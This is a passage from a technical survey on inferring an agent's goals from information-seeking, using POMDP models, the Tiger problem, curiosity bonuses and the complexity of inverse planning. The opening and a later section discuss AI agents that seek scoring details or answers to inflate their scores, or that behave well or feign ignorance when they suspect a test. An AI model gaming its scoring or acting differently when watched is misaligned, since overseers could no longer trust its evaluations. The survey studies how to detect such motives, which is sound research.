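A real agent may want both the answers and an account of the scoring to help it get a high score. It might then read the account and go on to look for the answers, or stop once it had either. If it stops after learning how the scoring works, it may have wanted to use that knowledge or may just have been curious. Another replay could separate these explanations by telling the agent that nobody will score its work. A curious agent would then still have a reason to search, but one that wanted the knowledge only to raise its score would not.

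Investigators would need to rule out that the extra text changes the agent's behaviour for some other reason. Okcu and colleagues added single sentences to their model's reasoning partway through. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Other sentences asserted that the model's second choice was correct. When the model was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, these made it switch every time, and even when it was at least 95% sure, it switched 62.5% of the time. The extra text in a replay should therefore state facts without hinting at what to do, and some replays should include irrelevant text of the same length for comparison.

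An agent that keeps searching is also hard to interpret. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment that made further searching pointless instead of supplying the missing information. Agents had up to eight actions to answer a question with a search tool, which in some runs returned only passages about something else. The researchers asked separate copies of the agents whether each result was useful, so that the question would not affect the search. The copies correctly called these results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions.

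Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right. Three smaller models kept searching until the deadline even when each search carried a penalty of 0.05, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They are more likely to be failing to act on their own judgements than to enjoy searching, since every model answered more questions correctly with a failing tool when the software made it stop after five useless results. An observer who treated them like the doctor choosing medical tests would nevertheless conclude that they enjoy searching.

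Claude Sonnet 5 did better. At the same point in a run, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result on. But when left to decide for itself, it used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the stopping rule would have ended the search.

A replay therefore needs a baseline from ordinary tasks. If an agent keeps searching 60% of the time after it has everything it needs for a harmless task, then searching at the same rate after it has learned how the scoring works is not a sign of a hidden motive.

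### When the agent doubts what it is told

The test also depends on the agent believing the information. Suppose an agent reads a note about the scoring and thinks it is correct with probability q. Acting on a false note would cost it L, and checking costs c and always reveals the truth. Checking pays when

(1 − q) × L > c

With L = 20 and c = 1, the agent should keep investigating unless it is more than 95% sure the note is correct. An observer who sees it continue cannot tell whether it wants something other than the information in the note, or wants that information but does not trust the note.

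One way to reduce the doubt is to put the information where the agent would normally look, such as in a file it already uses. Another is to vary how easily the agent can verify the note. If the agent is only checking the note, it should search less as verification gets easier, but if it has another goal, it should search about as much as before. The second method helps only if the agent recognises when a note is easier to verify.

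Asking the agent whether it believes the note may not be enough to find out. Zhang and colleagues' agents judged results correctly and then acted as if they had not. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk through it. Probes have a similar weakness, because they show what information an observer can extract from a model, which the model may not use to choose its actions.

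An agent that suspects a test may also stop searching because it expects someone to be watching. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with unwanted goals could behave well when that serves those goals. If the agent stops for that reason, its stopping is not evidence that it found what it was looking for in the note. If it suspects only that the replay differs from the original in some unknown way, Bellot and colleagues' result implies that the observer cannot use its behaviour in the original to rule out any decision in the replay.

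## What separates information-seeking from goal pursuit, and when nothing does

The student at the food trucks, the expert in Heaven/Hell and the doctor ordering tests all go to some trouble to learn something they can use. If they search in order to use the answer, they should stop once they have it, and what they do next should depend on what they found. They should skip the search if they already know the answer, and search less when searching is more trouble or when the answer matters less. A POMDP model predicts these patterns from the agent's rewards and beliefs, without a separate rule for each.

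| Mark of a useful search | Cases that show it | Other motives that would also produce it |
|---|---|---|
| It stops once the question is settled | Listening in the Tiger problem; the doctor's tests | Curiosity |
| Later actions depend on what the agent found | The student turning back from the Lebanese truck; the expert going to whichever arm the priest names | Curiosity, in an agent that also has a goal |
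| An informed agent skips it | The agent on the platform, as infants expect it to behave; the sign in Heaven/Hell | Curiosity |
| It shrinks as it gets dearer | The doctor's tests; the strong and weak puppets | Curiosity, or a liking for the activity |
| It shrinks as the stakes fall | Tetris players, who check less before short drops; the doctor's tests | None of these |

A curious agent also stops asking when it has nothing left to learn. To tell curiosity from a practical interest, the observer has to change how useful the answer is to the agent without changing how much there is to learn.

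Much of the support for these marks of information-seeking comes from calculations and simulated agents. The sign in Heaven/Hell is a thought experiment, and the studies with infants and children show what observers expect of a searcher rather than how searchers behave. The Tetris and treasure hunt studies did observe real people acting. In the treasure hunt, people mostly watched another character only when they could use what they saw.

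An agent can also seek information without showing every mark of it, so an observer who requires all the marks will misread agents that search clumsily. The light-dark agent would walk to the light even if someone told it its position on the way, and the language-model agents with a broken search tool kept searching after they had judged the results useless.

### Two listens and a door

In the original Tiger problem, an agent that wants the treasure does best to open a door once it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to want the treasure or simply to like listening. The observer hears what the agent hears, and the first two sounds come from the left. The probabilities below are assumed for the example.

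| Action | If it wants the treasure | If it likes listening | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens once | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Listens again | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Then opens the right-hand door | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Or listens a third time | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Or opens the left-hand door | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio for each action it sees. The first two listens leave the odds even, because both motives make them equally likely. If the agent then opens the right-hand door, the odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94 that it wants the treasure. If it listens a third time instead, that probability falls to 0.17.

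Part of this evidence comes from the match between the door and the sounds. An observer who could not hear the sounds would know only that the agent listened twice and then opened a door. The two sounds agree 74.5% of the time. If a treasure-seeker listens again with probability 0.9 when they disagree, it opens one of the doors at this point with probability 0.63, compared with 0.10 for the other agent. The odds are then only about 6 to 1 in favor of the treasure-seeker.

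Changing the setting can make even the first listen informative. Suppose a notice gives the tiger's location, and a treasure-seeker who has read it listens with probability 0.05, while an agent that likes listening still listens with probability 0.90. A single listen now gives odds of 18 to 1 that the agent likes listening.

### A bonus that Tiger cannot reveal

An agent may want the treasure and also be a little curious. We can represent the curiosity as a bonus of w for each bit by which the agent reduces its uncertainty. In the version of Tiger with an exit, no discounting and no limit on listening, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Its expected total bonus is therefore w(1 − h), where h is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains when it stops.

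| Lead at which the agent stops | Average reward without the bonus | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.99 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 5.16 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 4.19 | 0.011 |

Waiting for a lead of four instead of three lowers the average reward by 0.97 and removes another 0.038 bits, so it is worthwhile only if w is more than about 25.6. Below that, an agent that always takes the best action behaves as it would with no bonus, so no amount of data from this game would reveal its curiosity. The same holds whenever the best action is better than every alternative by some minimum margin, because a small enough bonus cannot close the gap. If two actions were tied, even a tiny bonus could decide between them.

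Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, ran planners with and without a bonus for information on a Tiger game that ends when a door opens. They measure information in nats (about 1.44 bits each), so the threshold of 25.6 per bit is about 37 per nat. The planner listened 4.28 times on average with no bonus, 4.22 times with a bonus of 1, and 4.20 times with a bonus of 20. Waiting for a lead of three takes 4.24 listens on average, so all three averages are consistent with that rule. In another test, bonuses of 50 and 100 lowered the average reward to 4.15 and 4.13, close to the 4.19 an agent earns by waiting for a lead of four.

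The bonus of 1 did change the planner's behavior in a task with lower stakes. A right answer there adds 1 to the reward, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and each observation subtracts 0.1 and is correct 75% of the time. The planner took an average of 3.22 observations without the bonus and 5.55 with it. These averages match waiting until one answer leads by two observations without the bonus and by three with it. A bonus of 0.64 per nat is enough to justify the longer wait.

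With softmax choice, the bonus has a small effect on choices in Tiger too. Suppose β = 1 and the agent values each option as though it will choose perfectly from then on. A treasure-seeker with a lead of two then opens a door too early 23.7% of the time, and a bonus of 1 per bit lowers this to 21.2%. An observer who saw only such choices would need about 1,600 of them, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the bonus exists. The observer would also need to know β, because raising β to 1.13 has the same effect as the bonus. Choices at a lead of three would help distinguish the two, since a higher β makes needless listening rarer there and a bonus makes it more common.

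A quicker test is to make the information useless by locking both doors permanently. An agent that wants only the treasure will then not listen if listening carries a penalty. The first listen still removes 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so an agent with a bonus of 1 per bit will listen if the penalty is below 0.39. At the usual penalty of 1 it would refuse, and the observer would again miss its curiosity. The observer can measure the bonus by lowering the penalty until the agent starts to listen. To check that the agent wants information, the observer should then tell it where the tiger is, since an agent that just likes the sound would keep listening.

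An agent that cares only about its own beliefs can be just as hard to detect. A ρ-POMDP is a POMDP whose rewards depend on beliefs. In such a model, an agent with no interest in treasure could get a reward when it stops listening, equal to what a treasure-seeker with the same belief would expect from its best choice of door or exit. It would then listen exactly as the treasure-seeker does, so an observer who saw only the listening in this game could not tell them apart. The observer might be able to if it also saw which door the agent opened or what the agent did when the doors were locked.

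### Does curiosity need a term of its own?

Active inference, a framework for modelling perception and action that began in neuroscience, gives curiosity its own term. An agent of this kind chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy, which in its most common form is

−E[ log P(o) ] − E[ KL(belief after o ‖ belief before o) ]

P is a probability distribution that gives higher probability to the observations the agent prefers, so log P(o) acts as a reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an observation moves the agent's belief. The expected value of this divergence is the information gain. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes information gain in this framework as an intrinsic objective.

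Decision theory omits the information-gain term, because the best policy in a POMDP already searches whenever searching raises its expected reward. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that trained agents can learn to explore without an exploration bonus if their environment has recurring structure and they have enough memory to use it. The origin of the expected free energy formula is also disputed. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), the formula is not the expected value of a variational free energy, despite its name, and researchers generally adopt it because it divides neatly into pragmatic value and information gain.

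Wei sets the question of origins aside and asks how much reward an agent loses by following the formula. The comparison involves a naive planner, which takes in every observation but plans as if no more will come, and a planner that looks ahead in the same way but receives the information bonus. Compared with the best POMDP policy, the naive planner loses at most

ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) × γ × R_max × G / (1 − γ)²

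This limit is lower by (C + 1) × G / (1 − γ) for the planner with the bonus. G is the average information gain under the best policy, R_max is the largest reward, and C is the upper bound on how much more often either planner reaches a given situation than the best policy does. The term ε measures how much the naive planner's valuations disagree with the best policy's choices.

So the bonus partly makes up for the value of information that the planner does not account for. But the guaranteed improvement can be very small. With γ = 0.99, the bonus lowers the second term of the limit by about 1% when R_max = 1 and by about 0.01% when R_max = 100. Lowering the limit on the loss also does not prove that the loss itself is lower.

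The result also depends on strong assumptions. The agent's preferences must be strong enough that the gain from using an observation outweighs the bonus lost by having less left to learn. Wei also assumes that ε is no larger for the planner with the bonus. This is reasonable if the bonus makes the planner act more like the best policy, but that is close to what the comparison is meant to establish. Every step must also bring an information gain of at least 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. Tiger contains only 1 bit in total, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

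Sophisticated inference, a newer version of active inference, anticipates future observations. Wei notes that such a planner would match the best POMDP policy without the information bonus, which may now distract it from its task. If the planner could look far enough ahead, the bonus would be a separate desire for information, but with a short horizon it can still help. In Cooper and Velasquez's diagnosis task, which has four possible conditions and two tests, a planner that looked three steps ahead was right 89.2% of the time without the bonus and 97.1% with it, and its average reward rose from −2.37 to −1.50.

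Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference also sets the size of the bonus, at 1 per nat, so nobody has to tune it. But the right size depends on the units of reward. If an experimenter recorded an agent's earnings in cents instead of dollars, a reward-maximiser would make the same choices, but a fixed bonus would matter a hundred times less. In the low-stakes task above, the bonus of 1 reduced the average reward from 0.49 to 0.39. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curiosity is Knowledge* that "sufficient curiosity" guarantees both sound learning and limited losses, but they warn that too much leads to needless exploration and offer guidelines for tuning it.

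Some recent experiments seem to show that agents will not search without the extra term. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, built a maze in which an agent can take a safe reward of 0.33 or try one of two squares, one worth +1 and the other −1. A cue reveals which square is worth +1.

| Planner | Visits the cue | Reaches the right square | Average reward |
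|---|---|---|---|
| No information term, cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| No information term, corrected for over-optimism about chance events | 0% | 44% | −0.12 |
| Information term, but later actions cannot depend on findings | 100% | 1% | −0.06 |
| Information term, and later actions can depend on findings | 100% | 98% | 0.97 |

The third planner looks every time but cannot plan to use what it sees, so observers can't assume that an agent that looks plans to use the information. The first two have no reason to look because, like the QMDP approximation, they let their imagined later actions depend on which square is right, whether or not they have seen the cue. Their behaviour does not show that reward alone fails to motivate a search. The cue raises the achievable reward from 0.33 to nearly 1, so a planner that maximised expected reward over its beliefs would visit it.

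Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, found a similar contrast in a version of Rock Sample. Only the planner with the full information term checked the rocks, and it earned 4.01 on average, while the others went straight to the exit and earned 1.00. But all of these planners hold their beliefs about the rocks fixed while they plan, so none can account for how a check would change its later actions. Cooper and Velasquez's planner does account for this. On a three-rock grid, without any bonus, it collected an average of 1.06 good rocks and only 0.08 bad ones, which it could hardly have done without checking.

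An observer should therefore not take a search as evidence of curiosity just because some planners search only with a bonus. Knowing how an artificial agent was trained can help, because developers sometimes add exploration bonuses to an agent's reward. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a bonus that never fades may leave the trained agent with a policy that is not the best for its task.

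Different forms of curiosity can also lead to different behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once or never. At the start, an agent can either find out whether the alarm will ring or turn on a display of partly random digits and colours. The display gives no information about the alarm, but an agent rewarded for surprising observations prefers it.

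Other rewards are higher when an agent learns slowly. Suppose the Tiger agent's reward is the total change in the probabilities it assigns to the two doors. Learning the tiger's position at once changes each probability by 0.5, for a reward of 1. If the agent listens first and then learns the truth, its expected reward is 1.21, because correcting its beliefs after a misleading sound adds to the total. If later gains count in full, information gain adds up to 1 bit either way. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of possible worlds, maximising total information gain never leads an agent to choose a strictly less informative way of exploring.

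### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

So far the observer has known how the agent plans and been unsure only of what it wants. An agent that does not foresee its own learning can look indifferent to its goal. In Tiger with an exit, the naive planner compares opening a door at once with walking away. It walks away unless the treasure is worth more than 100, since it has an even chance of losing 100 to the tiger. A planner that foresees what it could learn by listening would walk away only if the treasure were worth less than about 4.8. An observer who assumes the agent plans this way and sees it walk away will conclude that it places almost no value on the treasure, even if the agent values it at 90.

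Some planners account for only part of the value of information. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes an approximation that foresees one change in belief and then holds beliefs constant. With a treasure worth 10, such an agent would also walk away, because a single sound never changes its best choice. To tell whether an agent is short-sighted or indifferent to the treasure, the observer can play it three sounds from the same side, unprompted. If the agent wants the treasure, it should then open a door.

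The agent may also misjudge how accurate its senses are. If it thinks its hearing is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 85%, it will open a door at a lead of two instead of three. An observer who assumes the agent knows the true figure will infer that its penalty for meeting the tiger is less than 53, when the penalty is actually 100. The agent's misjudgment is hard to detect from its success rate. When Cooper and Velasquez's Tiger agents misjudged their hearing accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, they still chose the right door more than 96.7% of the time. The number of listens is a better clue, since overconfident agents listen less. An observer who can set the stakes could use that number to estimate how much the agent trusts its hearing, then apply the estimate in settings where the stakes are unknown.

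In a 2017 essay on using IRL to learn human values, Steinhardt and Evans discuss similar errors about what an agent knows, such as concluding that someone who walks to a closed café just wanted a walk. The obvious remedy is to infer beliefs along with preferences, as BToM does, and to allow for other flaws in the agent's reasoning. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers preferences, false beliefs and a weakness for immediate rewards together. In one example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on a third. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent actually prefers the café, because temptation can explain the doughnuts.

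This remedy works only for flaws that the observer has thought to include, and Evans and colleagues' model does not include agents that fail to foresee their own learning. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) takes a more general approach and estimates from behaviour how biased an agent's knowledge is and how much information it can process.

Long searches raise a further problem, which Steinhardt and Evans illustrate with someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model with the correct goal could predict all of them, but small errors in how it represents the plan could make it less accurate overall than the wrong model. The same problem can arise in Tiger when an agent listens many times before it opens a door. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight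 to predictions that are closely tied to the reward, which in Tiger means the choice of door.

It also helps to score each model by the probability it assigned to every action, as in the example with two listens, because one revealing action can then outweigh many uninformative ones. Steinhardt and Evans accept this in principle but point to language modelling, where for years simple models that ignored grammar predicted text better than grammar-based models.

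Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann published a more general objection in 2018. An agent's behaviour depends on its reward and on the planner that turns that reward into actions. If the observer knows neither, then for any reward, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour. An agent that wants to meet the tiger but always picks the worst plan for doing so will listen, open the safe door, skip the search when it is informed and listen less when the stakes fall. It behaves exactly like the treasure-seeker in every version of the game, so none of the tests above can distinguish them.

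A preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that absurd pairs of this kind can be about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. The observer therefore has to make an assumption about the planner that behaviour alone cannot supply, though it can be a modest one. If the observer assumes that the agent's choices usually serve its goals better than random ones would, it can reject the explanation that the agent wants to meet the tiger. The tests with notices, locked doors and changing prices can then again separate the remaining motives.

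## Where the computation becomes intractable

Notices, locked doors and changing prices help an observer only if it can work out how agents with different motives would respond to them. This takes a little arithmetic in the Tiger problem, but in a larger problem the observer has to solve a POMDP for every explanation it considers, often without knowing what the agent saw. Each part of this work has shortcuts, but some save time by leaving out the value of information.

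### Solving one POMDP

An agent with three actions and two possible observations has 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, possible histories after ten steps. A complete ten-step plan has to give an action for every sequence of observations the agent could have made before each step, which comes to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 actions. There are 3¹⁰²³ such plans, a number with 489 digits.

A planner does not need to list these plans, because it can compare actions at one history at a time. It may still have to go through most of the histories. Determining whether it can avoid this requires complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size.

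Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis gave the standard result in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). If the agent sees the true state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds for a fixed number of steps, and for an unlimited number if the agent maximises discounted or average reward.

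If the agent sees the state only partially and acts for a fixed number of steps, planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning belongs to this class because a planner can explore one history at a time and reuse the memory. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time method for planning would give one for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has ruled it out.

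Planning can be hard even without epistemic actions, as the following game shows. The environment secretly picks one clause from a long logical formula made up of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the agent has no way to find out which. The agent and a coin flip then take turns setting each letter to true or false, and the agent sees how the coin lands. The agent wins if the secret clause comes out true. Since any clause might be the secret one, the agent can be certain of winning only if it has a plan that makes every clause true however the coin lands. Deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The difficulty comes from the hidden clause, because an agent that could see it would only have to make that one clause true, which is easy.

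The 1987 theorem does not limit the length of the plan's description. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, requiring a short description makes the problem complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. This version still has no known polynomial-time method. The difficulty also depends on how the problem is written down. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for some very compact descriptions of a system, no method can compute the best policy in polynomial time.

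Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy for a POMDP has an expected reward above a given threshold. Their result covers total reward, with or without discounting, and average reward. With discounting, a planner can still approximate the best value to any accuracy by ignoring rewards far enough in the future. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first 917 steps adds less than 0.01. Without discounting, there is no such cut-off, and no algorithm can always approximate the best value either. The best policy may also need unlimited memory, as Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) note in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, whereas an agent that sees the true state needs none.

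### Solving it again for every hypothesis

BToM's observer considered 343 combinations of desires for the food trucks. If it also allowed for five possible levels of eyesight in the student, it would have 1,715 POMDPs to solve. Uncertainty about the student's starting belief need not add to this number, because BToM's planner computes the best action for every belief. A planner that works forward from a single belief would have to start again for each starting belief.

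Inference about fully observed agents involves the same repetition. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes most IRL methods as too slow to follow an agent in real time in a complex setting, because they solve a decision problem for every possible goal and starting state. Its own method assumes that the agent plans a limited distance ahead, and does new planning for a hypothesis only when the existing plan doesn't cover the next step. This saves time, but the agents it models already know their state, so they don't need to gather information.

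Another way to save time is to consider fewer goals. In a game called Block Words, people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models them as thinking of a few likely words and testing only those. The model is about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, uses a fraction of the computation, and reproduces the mistakes people make when the first letters are misleading. The same approach could fail when the agent is searching for something, because an observer who thinks only of goals in the direction the agent is walking may never consider that the agent wants a truck that isn't there.

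The observer also has to allow for what the agent might have seen. With five possible observations at each of 15 steps, there are about 30.5 billion sequences. BToM mostly avoids this problem because the student's position and the arrangement of the trucks determine what the student sees. Straub and colleagues' observer avoids it by describing the agent's possible beliefs with a single Gaussian distribution.

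A solution that needs less computation is to assume that the agent saw whatever was most likely, as Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) do in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. This can make an unlucky agent look like one that enjoys searching. In the example with two listens and a door, a treasure-seeker listens a third time with probability 0.19 if the first two sounds agreed and 0.90 if they did not. An agent that likes listening does so with probability 0.90 either way.

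Suppose the observer cannot hear the sounds. The most likely pair is two correct sounds, which agree. An observer who assumes this pair uses 0.19 and, starting from even odds, arrives at a probability of 0.17 that the agent wants the treasure. An observer who allows for the 25.5% chance that the sounds disagreed uses 0.37 and, from the same odds, arrives at 0.29.

### Agents that model the observer

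So far the agent has ignored the observer. But a radar operator who wants to hide the radar's goals would take the observer into account, and so would an AI agent that suspects it is being tested. The AI agent might read a file whose contents it already knows in order to seem ignorant.

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi's interactive POMDP, introduced in 2005, represents agents of this kind. The hidden state includes the physical world and the other agent's beliefs, rewards and way of planning. The other agent may in turn have a model of the first, so the modeller has to stop the nesting at some level. The agent at the lowest level treats everyone else as part of the environment. An agent one level up has to solve the lower agent's POMDP for every version of that agent it considers possible, and so on. With ten candidate models at each level, an agent three levels up has about 10³ =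 1,000 POMDPs to solve, and an observer has to repeat this for every hypothesis about that agent.

In the treasure hunt game, Ying, Truong and colleagues limited the computation by having the player watch an expert who had nothing to find out and did not watch the player. Planning for a team can be even harder. If agents share a reward but see different things, finding their best joint plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case.

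### When the agent may want several things

Inverse planning can be intractable even if planning itself takes no computation. In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues assume that the observer already has the probability of every action under every goal. They prove that Baker and colleagues' three maze models are then tractable, because each moment depends directly only on the one before it and, in some of the models, on a single lasting goal. The observer can therefore work through the path one step at a time without listing every sequence of subgoals.

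If the agent can pursue any number of separate goals at once, finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into an agent. Each variable in the formula becomes a goal that the agent either has or lacks, and each clause becomes an action that the agent takes only if its goals make the clause true. An observer who sees all the actions must then find a set of goals that makes every clause true, which is the NP-hard problem of Boolean satisfiability. Fifty yes-or-no goals have 2⁵⁰ combinations, and checking them all at 100,000 a second would take about 357 years.

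*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) summarises later results on which limits make the problem easier. A limit helps if the exponential part of the running time depends only on the quantities it keeps small.

| What is small | Is inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Actions observed, actions available, and number of goals | No |
| Actions observed, actions available, and possible values of each goal | No |
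| Number of goals, and possible values of each goal | Yes |
| Possible values of each goal, and doubt about the best explanation | Yes |

Zeppi and Blokpoel examined a proposal that culture makes people easier to understand by giving them shared habits and norms. They found that these could limit how many goals people pursue at once, but they knew of no cultural process that would limit the possible values of each goal, such as the trucks a student could want to reach. Every known tractable case requires a limit on those values. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) argue in *Intentional communication* that the difficulty of understanding what someone is trying to communicate also depends on the situation.

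BToM's three trucks and Choi and Kim's five features meet the condition in the third row because the researchers kept the lists short. Adding curiosity and a liking for the activity as possible motives lengthens the list. The last row helps less while an agent is still searching, because its possible motives may then be equally probable, as they were after two listens in Tiger.

### What shortcuts do to the value of information

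Most attempts to speed up inverse planning simplify the forward problem, and the simplifications differ in how much of the value of information survives.

| Shortcut | What it simplifies | Effect on the value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Belief grid | Rounds beliefs to fixed levels | Blurs small changes in belief |
| Point-based solver | Computes values at selected beliefs | Can miss it if the selection leaves out beliefs that a search would lead to |
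| Sampling | Simulates some possible futures | Correct on average, but can miss rare observations |
| Local linearisation | Plans around one path with Gaussian beliefs | Can reward going where sight is better, but not comparing separate possibilities |
| Limited memory | Restricts what the agent can remember | Loses it once the agent forgets what it saw |
| QMDP | Assumes all uncertainty will vanish after one step | Removes it |

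A grid with ten equal levels would treat leads of two, three and four in Tiger as the same belief, since each makes the agent more than 90% sure. A planner using that grid could not find that an agent with an exit should wait for a lead of three. Finer grids quickly become too large, because a belief about n states has n − 1 dimensions, so N levels in each would give up to N^(n−1) points.

Point-based solvers compute values at selected beliefs and estimate values at other beliefs using only the plans that were best at one of the selected ones. In Tiger with an exit, suppose a solver selects only the beliefs an agent could have after no sounds or one sound. Walking away is better than opening a door at all of these, so the solver discards the plan of opening a door. Without that plan, listening has no benefit, and the solver values the game at 0 instead of 5.16. If it also selects the beliefs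 after two matching sounds, it keeps the plan and can find that listening is worthwhile. SARSOP, a widely used solver of this kind, is designed to select the beliefs that a good policy would reach.

Sampling has a different weakness, which is that it can miss rare observations. If a look has a 1% chance of revealing something that would change the agent's choice, fifty simulated looks will all miss it about 60% of the time. An observer using a planner that samples would probably underestimate the agent's reason to look.

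### One policy for every hypothesis

Inverse rational control, a method from neuroscience, assumes that an animal acts sensibly given its own picture of the world, which may be wrong. An observer uses the method to infer both that picture and the animal's rewards. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tested this on a simulated animal that foraged at two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and a coloured light on each box gave an unreliable sign of whether it held food. The animal received a reward of 1 for finding food, a penalty of 0.4 for travelling between the boxes, and a penalty of 0.3 for opening one.

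The animal thought conditions changed faster than they did. For the first box, it believed that food had a 20% chance of appearing at each step and a 10% chance of disappearing, when the true figures were 15% and 5%. The observer saw its actions and the colours over 5,000 steps and had to estimate nine quantities. Testing every combination of seven values for each quantity would have meant solving more than 40 million POMDPs. Wu and colleagues instead calculated how a small change in each quantity would alter the animal's choices, then repeatedly adjusted their estimates to explain its behaviour better. They recovered values close to the animal's own, though this kind of search can stop at an explanation that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

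Their planner used a belief grid, so it partly accounted for the value of watching the colours before acting. The animal also received a reward of 0.2 for staying at a spot between the boxes, where it could rest and groom. An animal that stays there may be resting or waiting for a more promising colour. Because the method estimates the reward for staying, it can in principle distinguish these two explanations. The animal in this example did like to rest, so the example doesn't show what the method would infer about one that stayed only to watch the colours.

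Belief grids require too much computation when an animal moves freely through space. Daptardar and colleagues therefore trained one neural network to choose actions for every set of assumptions and rewards the observer might consider. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) developed the approach in a second paper with the same title. They gave the network a new set of assumptions and rewards in each round of training, along with the agent's current belief. The observer could then test another hypothesis by changing the network's inputs, without solving another POMDP.

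Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to catch fireflies by stopping close to where each one had briefly blinked on the ground. The agent can judge its speed from the moving texture of the ground but has no landmarks, so it has to keep track of its position as it goes. The observer's estimates from 500 attempts of about 5 to 15 steps each closely matched the agent's true assumptions and rewards. Kwon and colleagues also replaced the single best guess about what the agent had seen with 50 sampled sequences.

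The network receives the agent's uncertainty as well as its best estimate, so it could learn to seek information. Doing so is of little use in the firefly task, because the firefly has stopped blinking and the agent can't get a better look by moving. In a task where looking mattered, the network might not learn to do it. A first listen in Tiger helps only as part of a longer sequence, and a network learning by trial and error might stop listening before it found that sequence. The same error would then affect every hypothesis the observer tested.

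### Limited memory and a stated task

Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) handled larger problems in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* by restricting the agent's memory. Their method looks for a reward and a policy that together reproduce the expert's average rewards. Many policies may do this, so it chooses the one with the highest causal entropy, the one whose actions are most random given what has happened so far. This avoids attributing habits to the expert that the demonstrations don't support.

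The difficult part is to make sure that the policy uses only what the agent observes. For an agent without memory, the condition is

ν(s, a) = μ(s) × Σ over z of O(z | s) σ(a | z)

μ(s) measures how often the agent is in state s, ν(s, a) how often it takes action a there, and σ(a | z) is the probability that it takes action a after observing z. Both μ and σ are unknown, and multiplying them makes the problem non-convex, so a search can stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Djeumou and colleagues replace the product with a linear approximation near the current policy and solve the resulting linear program. They then calculate the new policy's actual performance and keep the policy only if it improves on the current one.

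This planner was compared with SARSOP on problems with known rewards. In Intercept, the agent has to catch another player before that player escapes. In Evade, it has to avoid a faster player, and in Avoid, it has to slip past two patrols. Each solver had an hour.

| Problem | States | Observations | Value, Djeumou and colleagues | Time (seconds) | Value, SARSOP | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
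| Maze, no memory | 17 | 11 | 39.24 | 0.1 | 47.83 | 0.24 |
| Maze, 10 memory states | 161 | 101 | 46.32 | 2.04 | – | – |
| Obstacle | 627 | 5 | 19.59 | 14.22 | 19.80 | 0.1 |
| Intercept | 1,321 | 1,025 | 19.83 | 10.28 | 19.83 | 13.71 |
| Intercept, with slipping | 1,321 | 1,025 | 19.81 | 13.18 | 19.81 | 81.19 |
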